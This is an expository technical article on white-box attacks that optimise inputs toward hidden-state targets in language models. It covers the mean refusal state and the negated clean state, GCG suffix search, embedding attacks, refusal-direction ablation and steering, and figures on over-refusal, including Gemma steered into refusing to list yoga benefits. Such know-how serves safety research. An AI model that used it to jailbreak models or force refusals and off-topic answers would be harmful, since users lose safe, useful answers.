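# Hidden-state targets in attacks on language models: the mean refusal state and the negated clean state

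## Hidden states, refusals and optimised inputs

A large language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers), transforms them through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. The intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. Some features of a model's behaviour, including whether it will refuse a request, correspond to recognisable regions and directions among those states. This is useful to people who study models, but also to an attacker, who can pick a point in the space and look for input text that moves the model there. The best-known attacks of this sort push a model away from refusal, but two other targets have different purposes. The refusal mean, which is the average hidden state of prompts that the model refuses, should make the model turn down harmless requests. The negated clean target, which is the hidden state of the unmodified prompt with every sign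 flipped, should make the answer lose the meaning of the request.

### One prompt, from text to next token

Suppose a user asks a chat model for three benefits of yoga. Software first wraps the request in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn, and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's reply. A tokeniser then splits the whole string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own embedding, a vector that stays the same wherever the token appears (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). The model's computation starts from these input embeddings.

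Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give a compact account of the rest. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector that the model holds for token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. That vector is the hidden state, also called an activation. Each layer updates it in two steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

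The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add to the existing vector rather than replacing it, so a change at one layer tends to carry forward into later layers.

The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at token $i$ draws only on tokens 1 to $i$. The hidden state for an early word therefore cannot reflect the words after it, while the state at the last token of the template can reflect the entire prompt. After the final layer, the model converts that last token's state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it, and runs again.

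### Where refusals come from

A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues text. Developers then train it further on example answers, human ratings, or pairs of answers in which one is preferred. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes pairs for harmless prompts in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. Most harmful prompts yielded no pair because the already fine-tuned model never complied and so never produced a bad answer.

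OpenAI's older safety training taught models either to comply in full or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how brittle this can be. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety, so a partial answer can score higher than a refusal. A target built from refusals assumes that the model refuses in a recognisable way, so it fits the older approach better.

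Refusal training usually also causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models by three methods and measured both over-refusal and harmful compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, preference training cut compliance with the harmful prompts of one benchmark from 65.5% to 1.2%, but raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 6.0% to 34.4%. Under plain fine-tuning on example answers, those refusals reached 59.6%. Gemma-2-9B, trained on examples that reason about safety before deciding, over-refused only 0.8% of the time, though its harmful compliance on the first benchmark was 7.9%. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) cites recent work that attributes such errors to overgeneralisation from words or topics. This ought to interest an attacker who wants refusals, because the model already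 tends to refuse on superficial grounds.

Much of a refusal depends on its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared aligned models with their base versions token by token and found the largest differences at the start of the reply. When both kinds of model had to begin with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", the base models came much closer to appearing safe.

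The first word of the reply comes from the hidden state at the last template token, so that is the natural place to look for a coming refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this state with the one at the last token of the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues explain in a forum post of the same title that they made the comparison because deleting the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests. To tell harmfulness apart from refusal, they looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model refused. A refusal mean taken at the end of the template may therefore not represent the same thing as one taken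 a few tokens earlier.

The layer matters too. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes translating intermediate states into vocabulary words. In an aligned model, refusal words appeared in the later layers. After fine-tuning on harmful data, affirmative and code-related words appeared in those layers instead.

The last token before the reply is a good place to read refusal for plain requests, but the state there can be ambiguous for deceptive ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) plotted a Llama model's hidden states for benign and harmful conversations, including jailbreaks. The two groups overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated only when the researchers re-inserted the assistant marker partway through the reply. There, a linear classifier exceeded 99.5% accuracy across several model families.

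### Attackers, access and aims

An adversarial input is an input altered, usually by an algorithm, to make a model misbehave. In the most common attack on language models, the attacker leaves the user's request intact and appends a suffix, a run of tokens that often reads as gibberish. Such a suffix is much easier to find with white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, hidden states and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would change the loss, a number the attacker chooses. Hidden-state attacks require white-box access to some model, because an ordinary chat interface reveals neither the target hidden state nor the distance to it.

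Attacks that use the same search procedure can have different aims. A jailbreak makes the model comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. An induced refusal makes the model decline a harmless request, so the user loses a useful answer. Semantic drift makes the model give an answer that no longer addresses what the user asked. Each aim needs its own test of success. Testing a jailbreak requires a judge of harmful content. Many researchers detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, though Arditi and colleagues concede that this method does not check whether the text is coherent. Testing for drift requires some comparison of meaning.

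Drift can also arise by accident. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) warned that a jailbreak search which targets only the first word of the reply might produce a suffix instructing the model to forget the request and tell a joke. When they joined several suffixes into one long string, GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. These are failures for a jailbreaker, but an attacker who wants the answer to lose the original meaning would count at least the joke as a success.

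### Searching for an input

Zou and colleagues gave their search a loss on output words. The attacker picks an affirmative opening, $y^\star$, and looks for the suffix $s$ that makes it most probable after the prompt $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log P\big(y^\star \mid p, s\big)$$

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this quantity as the model's "surprise" at the target words. If the model starts by agreeing, it usually continues that way.

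The easiest way to lower such a loss is to optimise embeddings instead of words. Embeddings are continuous vectors, so an attacker who can feed them straight into the model can adjust them by gradient descent. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, triggered the chosen opening for every request they tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. The resulting vectors match no words, so nobody can type them into a chat window, and they do not transfer directly between models because embedding spaces differ. The threat is confined to models that the attacker runs. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, argue that this still matters because someone with an open model on consumer hardware can produce harmful text without using a commercial service.

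Searching over real tokens is harder because they can't be changed in small steps, and trying every replacement at every position would take far too long. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the 2023 method of Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to narrow the candidates. An embedding lookup isn't differentiable, but *ADAPT* (2026) explains that it gives the same result as multiplying the embedding matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else. That multiplication is differentiable, and its gradient is used to estimate how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. GCG keeps the most promising replacements at each position and draws a random batch of single-token swaps from them. Because the gradient describes tiny changes and a token swap is a large one, GCG runs the model on each swap to get the true loss. It then adopts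 the best swap and repeats the process.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt, an earlier method, mainly in that it considers token swaps at every position in each round, while AutoPrompt fixes one position in advance. When Zou and colleagues tried to force models to output exact harmful strings, this change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna-7B and from 3% to 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Many variants have followed. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) sorts current text optimisers into those that use gradients to swap tokens, those that optimise continuous vectors and then project them back onto real tokens, and those that need only the value of the loss.

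The loss in GCG doesn't have to concern output words. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's software, the loss is interchangeable, and one of their worked examples steers a model's activations along a chosen direction. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a GCG search that minimises a loss computed across several hidden layers to find tokens that strengthen a safety instruction.

A hidden-state loss measures how far the current hidden state is from the target. One option is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Another uses cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores lengths:

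$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The choice of measure matters because a state can have a cosine similarity near 1 with the target and still be far from it in Euclidean distance.

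A loss on output words requires the attacker to specify those words in advance. This is simple for a refusal, which tends to open with a stock phrase, but an attacker cannot predict the wording of an incoherent answer. A hidden-state loss needs no target words, but it is indirect, so the attacker can reach the target state at one layer while later layers still produce an ordinary answer.

A suffix is text, so unlike an optimised embedding, an attacker can enter it into a model they cannot inspect. A suffix that works on such a model has transferred. In 2023 Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. They counted a request as broken if any suffix worked, and broke 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and the differences between their results are more informative than any single figure.

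Optimising a suffix harder does not necessarily make it transfer better to other prompts. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that suffixes with a poor loss on their own prompt worked on other prompts 71.3% of the time, against 46.3% for well-optimised ones. On two of the models, transfer between prompts was below 1%. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models to study what predicts transfer. Similarity of meaning between prompts was a weak predictor. Suffixes did better when the new prompt only weakly activated the model's refusal direction, and when the suffix itself pushed the hidden state strongly away from that direction. This suggests that a text's effect on hidden states can carry over from one prompt to another. However, the evidence comes from jailbreaks,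 and pushes toward refusal may not transfer equally well.

### Where hidden-state targets came from

Optimising an input towards a hidden-state target began with images. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a picture imperceptibly so that its internal representation in a neural network mimicked that of an unrelated picture, the guide. They minimised the Euclidean distance between the two representations while capping the change to any pixel. The objective did not include the class label, yet in a test on 100 random pairs the network gave the altered image the guide's label 95% of the time. Other networks misclassified 54% of such images on average, though usually not as the guide. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that this approach requires a target image and a layer, whereas attacks on output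 scores require a label. Of this image work, *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* by Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) is closest to the refusal mean, because its target was also an average, taken over the representations of up to 50 photographs of one person. They changed other people's photographs until face-recognition systems, using Euclidean or cosine distance, accepted them as that person. Attacks on language models, including AutoPrompt and later GCG, at first targeted output tokens. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that in 13 open chat models a single direction, the mean hidden state of harmful prompts minus that of harmless ones, largely controls refusal, which gave text attacks an internal target.

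## How the target is built and what the mathematics implies

The choice of hidden-state target and loss matters. The hidden state of a harmless prompt can look almost identical to a raw average of refusal states, and one natural loss has a gradient of exactly zero where the search begins.

### Four targets

Fix one layer and one token position, and write $h(p)$ for the hidden state that prompt $p$ produces there. To build the refusal mean, the attacker collects $n$ exemplar prompts that the model refuses and averages their states:

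$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(p_i)$$

The mean refusal state is a point in the same space as the hidden states. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the states of harmless prompts into a point $\mu$ and scores a harmful prompt by the distance $\|h(p)-\mu\|$ between its hidden state $h(p)$ and $\mu$.

The refusal direction requires two sets of prompts. If $\mu_{+}$ is the mean state of harmful prompts and $\mu_{-}$ the mean state of harmless ones, then

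$$r = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Arditi and colleagues point out that both the direction and the length of $r$ are meaningful. It lies along the axis on which the two averages differ, and its length is the distance between them. The unit vector $\hat r$ keeps only the direction. If the attacker uses the same refused harmful prompts for both targets, then $m = \mu_{-} + r$, so the refusal mean is the average for harmless prompts plus the refusal direction. The sign of this direction differs between papers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, a 2026 paper, subtracts in the opposite order, so adding its vector suppresses refusal.

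Another way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier on the hidden states of refused and answered prompts:

$$P(\text{refuse}\mid h) = \sigma\big(\langle w,h\rangle + \beta\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$ so that refused prompts get high probabilities and answered prompts get low ones. The states with a probability of one half form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. The unit normal, $\hat w = w/\|w\|$, therefore points along the shortest path across the boundary.

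The negated clean target is the easiest to compute. If $p_0$ is the original input, then

$$c = h(p_0), \qquad t = -c$$

To build the negated clean state, the attacker needs no exemplars or labels, just one run of the model on the original input. But each request has its own clean state, so the attacker must compute a new target each time, whereas the same refusal mean can be used for all requests.

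### Mean differences as classifiers

Any direction, including the refusal direction $\hat r$, becomes the normal of a linear classifier once someone picks a threshold $\tau$ and predicts refusal whenever $\langle h,\hat r\rangle > \tau$. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models*, use this to reinterpret a common jailbreak that deletes the component of each hidden state along $\hat r$. In their account, the deletion projects the state onto the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is least confident. They argue that a jailbreaker should push further, into the region where the model reliably answers. By the same logic, an attacker who wants refusals should push past the boundary into the refusal region.

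The mean difference $r$ does not always give the best linear classifier. Suppose the refused and answered states form two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the states spread in each direction. The best linear classifier then has a normal proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}r$, which points the same way as $r$ if the clouds are round but generally not if they are stretched. For example, if $r=(2,2)$ and the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the normal is proportional to $(0.5,2)$. This is about 31 degrees away from $r$ because the classifier gives less weight to the noisier axis.

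Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of two earlier methods in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*. Those methods derive a direction from the overall differences between malicious and safe instructions, so the direction depends on how the whole dataset is distributed. In unlucky cases, it can be perpendicular to the normal of the decision boundary that Xu, Huang and colleagues' classifier learns. Their classifiers are also an imperfect guide to refusal, because they separate malicious from safe instructions rather than refused from answered ones.

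The mathematics does not determine which direction an attacker should use. Moving a hidden state along the normal to the classifier's boundary changes its classification with the smallest edit, but the researcher fitted that boundary, and the model may not use the same one. The mean difference at least connects two averages of states that real prompts produced. Only experiments that edit the states can show which direction the model responds to.

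### Exemplars, layer and token position

The exemplars determine what the average represents. Arditi and colleagues computed their means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used another 32 of each for validation. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, sampled 500 of each. With $n$ exemplars, the noise in the average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but adding exemplars can't remove anything they all share. If every refused prompt is about weapons, the refusal mean will partly represent weapons. If every refused prompt is harmful, the mean will mix harmfulness with refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that the two are separable. An attacker who wants a cleaner target could include harmless prompts that the model refuses by mistake.

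A single average also captures little of the variation among refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a 2026 paper, reports that diverse refusal openings can raise the stable rank of the refusal states, a measure of roughly how many directions they occupy. The more directions they occupy, the less well one mean represents any particular refusal.

One way to choose a layer is to find where refusal is easiest to detect. Xu and colleagues tested their classifier at each layer of several models. In the aligned Vicuna and Llama-2 models, accuracy passed 95% at the tenth or eleventh layer and 98% by the last layers, while in Alpaca, which has no safety training, it was much lower. The project page for *Latent-space Attacks for Refusal Evasion in Language Models* shows refused and answered prompts overlapping in the early layers and separating in the middle ones. *Refusal Before Decoding*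 (2026) also trained a classifier at every layer, found that it could predict refusal long before the last layer, and used the most accurate layers to decide where to attack. Stopping at a middle layer also saves computation, because the search doesn't have to run the rest of the model.

Changing the state at a layer where refusal is easy to detect may not change the answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested a candidate vector for every layer and every template token after the instruction, and kept the one that best removed refusal when deleted and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) ranked its candidates only by how much deleting them reduced refusals of harmful prompts. That ranking suits a jailbreak, but an attacker who wants to cause refusals would do better to rank candidates by how well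 they cause them.

Researchers also measure the state at different tokens. Yu and colleagues used the last token of the user's turn. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* uses the last token of the whole templated input, and *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* uses the first token of the assistant's turn. The choice matters more once the attacker adds a suffix. The last token of the instruction then belongs to the suffix, so its state and the clean state come from different words. The last template token stays the same but moves to a later position, so the attacker can make a fair comparison by matching it by its role in the template.

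The attacker must decide whether to normalise the exemplars, scaling each to unit length, before averaging them. In a raw average, longer vectors count for more. Normalising removes that imbalance but also discards the typical length of a refused state. If the attacker normalises the exemplars and measures straight-line distance, the current state must be scaled as well.

### Three losses

Given a target $t$, or a direction $\hat r$, the attacker can minimise any of these:

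$$L_{\cos}(h) = 1-\cos(h,t), \qquad L_{\mathrm{sq}}(h)=\|h-t\|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{proj}}(h)=-\langle h,\hat r\rangle$$

Unlike the cosine loss, squared distance depends on the length of the state. The projection loss rewards only movement along one direction. An attacker can also replace $\hat r$ with the classifier normal $\hat w$.

Squared distance and projection treat the content of a request quite differently. Splitting the distance to the refusal mean into a part along $\hat r$ and a remainder gives

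$$\|h-m\|^2 = \langle h-m,\hat r\rangle^2 + \big\|(h-m)_{\perp}\big\|^2$$

where $\perp$ marks the part at right angles to $\hat r$. The remainder includes whatever the state encodes about the topic, wording and language of the request. Averaging over many exemplars washes most of this out of $m$, so minimising squared distance also pushes the request's own content toward a bland average. This isn't necessary for refusal. The refused exemplars themselves are scattered around $m$, and their average squared distance from it equals their total variance. The model refuses them anyway.

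The projection loss avoids this waste, but unlike squared distance, it has no minimum. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is $-\hat r$ everywhere, so moving the state further along $\hat r$ always lowers the loss, even in regions that no ordinary prompt occupies.

### Why a raw mean can mislead

The hidden states of many models are not centred on zero. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, describe each state in a set of examples as a sum of three parts:

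$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Here $f$ represents the behaviour that the examples share, $b$ is an offset common to all of the model's states, and $v_i$ is specific to example $i$. If the $v_i$ are independent and centred on zero, they cancel when averaged over many examples. The offset remains, so the average state approaches $\alpha f + b$, where $\alpha$ is the average of the $\alpha_i$.

Jorgensen and colleagues showed how much this can obscure the behaviour. They averaged the states that GPT-2 XL produced for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and found the vocabulary words that best matched each average. The top five words were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After the researchers subtracted the average state for general text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", the science fiction list included "interstellar"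 and the sports list included "victorious".

A toy example with three coordinates shows what the offset does to a refusal mean. Let the shared part be $b=(10,0,0)$, the refusal mean $m=(10,2,0)$ and the clean state $c=(10,-1,1)$. The second coordinate stands for refusal and the third for something particular to the request. For simplicity, let the harmless mean equal $b$, so that $\hat r=(0,1,0)$. The raw cosine between the clean state and the refusal mean is

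$$\cos(c,m)=\frac{100-2+0}{\sqrt{102}\,\sqrt{104}}\approx 0.95$$

By this measure, the harmless prompt's state is already close to the refusal state. Subtracting the shared part $b$ from both vectors leaves $(0,-1,1)$ and $(0,2,0)$, which have a cosine of $-0.71$ and so point in mostly opposite directions. The table compares the clean state with two other states.

| State | Raw cosine to $m$ | Cosine after subtracting $b$ | Distance to $m$ | Projection on $\hat r$ |
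|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean state, $(10,-1,1)$ | 0.95 | −0.71 | 3.2 | −1 |
| Moved toward refusal, $(10,1,0.5)$ | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Larger shared part, $(20,-1,1)$ | 0.97 | −0.10 | 10.5 | −1 |

The move to $(10,1,0.5)$ takes the state most of the way to the refusal mean, but it raises the raw cosine by only 0.04, while the centred cosine rises by 1.60. An attacker who watched only the raw cosine would think the state had barely moved, and one who treated a raw cosine of 0.95 as success would never move the state, because it already meets that threshold at the start.

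In the last row, doubling the shared coordinate raises both cosines even though the refusal coordinate doesn't change. Centring doesn't fix this, because subtracting a fixed $b$ leaves the extra 10 in place. The projection correctly stays at −1, and the distance grows.

Centring matters only for the cosine. Subtracting the same $b$ from both vectors doesn't change the distance between them, and it shifts every projection by the same constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The refusal direction is already centred. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* subtracts the harmless mean from the state of each harmful prompt, and the average of the results is $r$. A refusal mean centred in this way is therefore the same vector as the refusal direction, as long as both use the same exemplars.

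The attacker still has to choose which average to subtract. Subtracting the average over general text removes the model's overall offset but leaves everything common to chat requests, such as the template and the form of an instruction. Subtracting the average over harmless instructions removes these too, so it isolates refusal better.

The effect of centring depends on the model. Jorgensen and colleagues measured the average cosine between pairs of unrelated states and found a large offset in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, and a much smaller one in Llama-2. Even a small offset can matter along the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues noted that the component of harmless prompts along this direction may not be near zero. In early small-scale tests, setting the component to zero made the model perform significantly worse, so they set it to the harmless average instead.

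### The negated target and its missing gradient

Flipping the sign of one vector flips the sign of the cosine, so $\cos(h,-c)=-\cos(h,c)$. For the negated clean target the cosine loss becomes

$$L_{\cos}(h)=1-\cos(h,-c)=1+\cos(h,c)$$

Minimising this loss is therefore the same as minimising the cosine similarity to the clean state $c$. The search is identical whether an attacker describes the goal as moving toward $-c$ or away from the direction of $c$.

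The trouble is that the search often starts at $c$, where the cosine is at its maximum. Write the cosine as $\langle h,\hat c\rangle/\|h\|$, with $\hat c = c/\|c\|$ and $\hat h = h/\|h\|$. The quotient rule gives

$$\nabla_h \cos(h,c)=\frac{1}{\|h\|}\Big(\hat c-\cos(h,c)\,\hat h\Big)$$

At $h=c$ the cosine is 1 and $\hat h=\hat c$, so the bracket is zero. The chain rule multiplies this zero vector by a matrix that describes how the hidden state responds to each part of the input, so the input gradient is zero too. Averaging the loss over several layers and tokens doesn't help, because every term's gradient is zero at the same starting point.

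Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers (2024), in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss*, give the size of the gradient as $\sin\varphi/\|h\|$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The gradient is zero when the vectors point in the same or opposite directions. *On the Dynamics Under the Unhinged Loss and Beyond* (2023) describes the same zero gradients in classifier training and adjusts its loss to avoid them.

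Draganov and colleagues studied image models that learn to pull pairs of vectors together. They found that opposite vectors were rarely a problem, since by the sixteenth pass through the data at most 1% of pairs were more than 90 degrees apart. An attacker who wants to reach the negated clean state $-c$, however, starts 180 degrees away from it, which is the worst possible angle.

A continuous search must start from a non-zero change to the input, usually a random one, to avoid the zero gradient. If this change turns the hidden state by a small angle $\varphi$, the gradient is about $\varphi/\|h\|$, which is small but not zero. In simulations on random vectors, Draganov and colleagues found that large angles roughly doubled the number of steps needed, but large vector lengths multiplied it by about 100. The search may therefore need larger steps if the hidden states are long. The gradient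 first turns the state further in the direction it has already turned, so different random starts can end in different places. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) minimise the same cosine in an attack on audio, starting from either random noise or a recording of bells.

The zero gradient is less of a problem for searches over tokens. If GCG starts from the original prompt and replaces its words, the gradient is zero for every possible swap, so it can't narrow down the candidates in the first round. But GCG also runs the model on the swaps it draws, and any swap that changes the hidden state's direction lowers its cosine with $c$. The first round is therefore a random search, and later rounds can use the gradient. If the attacker appends a suffix instead, the state usually differs from $c$ at the start.

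Squared distance to the negated target doesn't have this problem:

$$\nabla_h\|h+c\|^2=2(h+c)=4c \quad\text{at } h=c$$

However, this holds only if the attacker measures the distance to $-c$. An attacker who instead maximises $\|h-c\|^2$, the squared distance from the clean state, gets a gradient of $2(h-c)$, which is zero at $c$. Moving toward $-c$ and moving away from $c$ are equivalent under the cosine but not under squared distance. Scaling both vectors to unit length also makes the gradient zero at $c$ again, because the squared distance between unit vectors is $2-2\cos$, as Draganov and colleagues note.

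The negated target gives a better gradient than the refusal mean, but it is farther from the clean state. In the toy example the negated target is $(-10,1,-1)$, which is $2\|c\|=2\sqrt{102}\approx 20.2$ from the clean state, while the refusal mean is only $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$ away. Most of the 20.2 comes from flipping the shared coordinate from 10 to −10, which has nothing to do with what the user asked. If every ordinary state has a value near 10 in that coordinate, no ordinary state is near the target, and it's an open question whether any text could reach it.

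An attacker could instead reverse only what is particular to the request, by reflecting the clean state through the shared part:

$$t' = 2b-c=(10,1,-1)$$

This point is just 2.8 away. That distance makes sense if zero is not a natural reference point for hidden states. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, a 2024 paper, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes representations with a constant term from those without one, and finds that edits that omit the constant can make a model produce nonsense. A researcher trying to control refusal would want to avoid this, but an attacker who wants the answer to lose its meaning might not mind.

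### What negation does to the output

There is one place where negating a hidden state has an exactly predictable effect, which is after the final layer. Many recent models apply RMS normalisation there, dividing the state by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned number. A matrix $W$ then turns the result into one score per vocabulary token:

$$z(h)=W\,N(h), \qquad N(h)=g\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d+\epsilon}}$$

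In this formula $d$ is the number of coordinates, $g$ holds the learned numbers, $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Negating $h$ leaves the denominator unchanged and flips the numerator, so $N(-h)=-N(h)$. Since $W$ is linear and adds no bias,

$$z(-h)=-z(h)$$

Every score changes sign, so the ranking reverses, and the token that was most likely becomes the least likely. The softmax turns this into a neat rule for probabilities. If token $i$ had probability $p_i$ before, its new probability is

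$$p_i'=\frac{1/p_i}{\sum_j 1/p_j}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, negating the state changes them to about 1%, 10% and 89%. An added bias in either the normalisation or the output map would break the exact reversal, because the bias doesn't change sign with the state.

The least likely token is seldom an antonym of the most likely one, so reversing the ranking doesn't generally reverse the meaning. When Jorgensen and colleagues matched their uncentred story averages to the vocabulary of GPT-2 XL, the lowest-ranked entries were mostly junk, such as control characters and fragments of web code like "actionGroup" and "walmartstore". Negating those averages would bring the junk to the top. The mathematics therefore implies that a fully negated final state would lead to an irrelevant next token rather than a fluent answer that says the reverse.

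Negating the state at an earlier layer has no such guarantee, because the later layers don't simply preserve the negation. If $F(h)$ is everything the later layers add to the state $h$, they turn $h$ into $h+F(h)$ and $-h$ into $-h+F(-h)$. The second output is the exact negation of the first only if $F(-h)=-F(h)$.

The MLP breaks this condition. A simple MLP unit passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero, so an input of 3 gives 3, but an input of −3 gives 0 instead of −3. The smoother units in current models are also asymmetric. Attention sets how much the current token draws from each of the others by multiplying a vector from the current token with vectors from the others. If the attacker negated the state of every token, both factors would change sign, and without bias terms the weights would stay the same. But if the attacker negates only one token's state, its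 products with the other tokens change sign, and it draws on different parts of the prompt. The effect on the output then depends on the model and the prompt, and can only be found by experiment.

### A destination and a departure

The refusal mean $m$ is a meaningful target because it averages states from real prompts that the model refused. Even a state halfway between $c$ and $m$ is closer to typical refused states than $c$ was, though it may not be close enough for the model to refuse.

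The negated clean target isn't based on any such examples, and nobody has observed how the model behaves there. A search that falls short of it has only moved away from the original state, and in a space with thousands of dimensions there are a great many ways to do that. The toy example includes two very different ones. The states $(10,1,1)$ and $(10,-1,-1)$ both have a cosine of 0.98 with the clean state, so the clean-state loss scores them equally. Yet $(10,1,1)$ has moved toward refusal, while $(10,-1,-1)$ has kept its refusal coordinate and changed only the part particular to the request. The model might decline in the first case and answer a different question in the second, and the attacker can't tell from the loss which to expect.

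## Experiments that edit hidden states directly

Researchers can learn how a model behaves at a given hidden state by editing the state while the model runs and reading the answer, without finding an input that produces that state. If the model then declines a harmless request, the edit caused the refusal. Editing the state by adding a vector is called activation steering, and it is the most direct test of whether a refusal target affects the model's behavior.

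### The founding experiment

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models through preference optimisation. The harmful example requests came from three published collections. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, such as to describe two benefits of going to college.

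The researchers had a candidate vector for every layer and template token, too many to judge by generating full replies. They used a shortcut instead. A given model tends to open its refusals with one of very few tokens (for Gemma, just "I"), so they summed the probabilities of those tokens and took the log-odds:

$$s=\log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A score above zero means a refusal opening is more likely than not. The average score was calculated on harmful prompts after deleting the candidate direction, and on harmless prompts after adding the candidate vector. A third measurement was how much deletion changed the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts.

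A candidate had to score above zero when added and change the probabilities on harmless prompts only slightly when deleted. It also couldn't come from the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might just encode the word "I". Of the candidates that passed, the one whose deletion lowered refusal the most was chosen. The chosen vectors therefore only had to meet a minimum for causing refusal, and some barely did. Llama-3 70B's scored 0.126, which is a 53% chance of a refusal opening, while Llama-3 8B's scored 7.681, which is more than 99.9%.

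The best token position and layer also varied across models. The chosen vector came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models and from an earlier one in the other four. Its layer was about a quarter of the way through Llama-2 70B but more than three quarters of the way through Qwen 72B.

For the main test, the researchers added the full vector $r$ to the state of every token at the chosen layer:

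$$h' = h + r$$

The experiment used 100 new harmless instructions, and a reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of 12 stock phrases. The unedited models rarely refused these instructions, but adding the vector made them refuse. Asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It also declined to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be illegal and unethical.

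The reverse edit removes the component along the refusal direction at every layer and token:

$$h' = h-\langle h,\hat r\rangle\,\hat r$$

With this edit, Llama-3 8B refused 1 of 100 harmful requests, down from 95. A separate safety classifier rated 97 of the replies safe before the edit and 15 after it. Removing the direction prevents refusals and adding it produces new ones, which together are the evidence for calling the direction causal.

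Adding $r$ is closely related to targeting the refusal mean, because it moves the average harmless state exactly onto the average harmful one. Each prompt's state keeps its own deviation from the average, so it still contains information about the topic and wording of the request. The experiment therefore supports moving a state by the difference between the averages, but it doesn't test replacing the state with the refusal mean.

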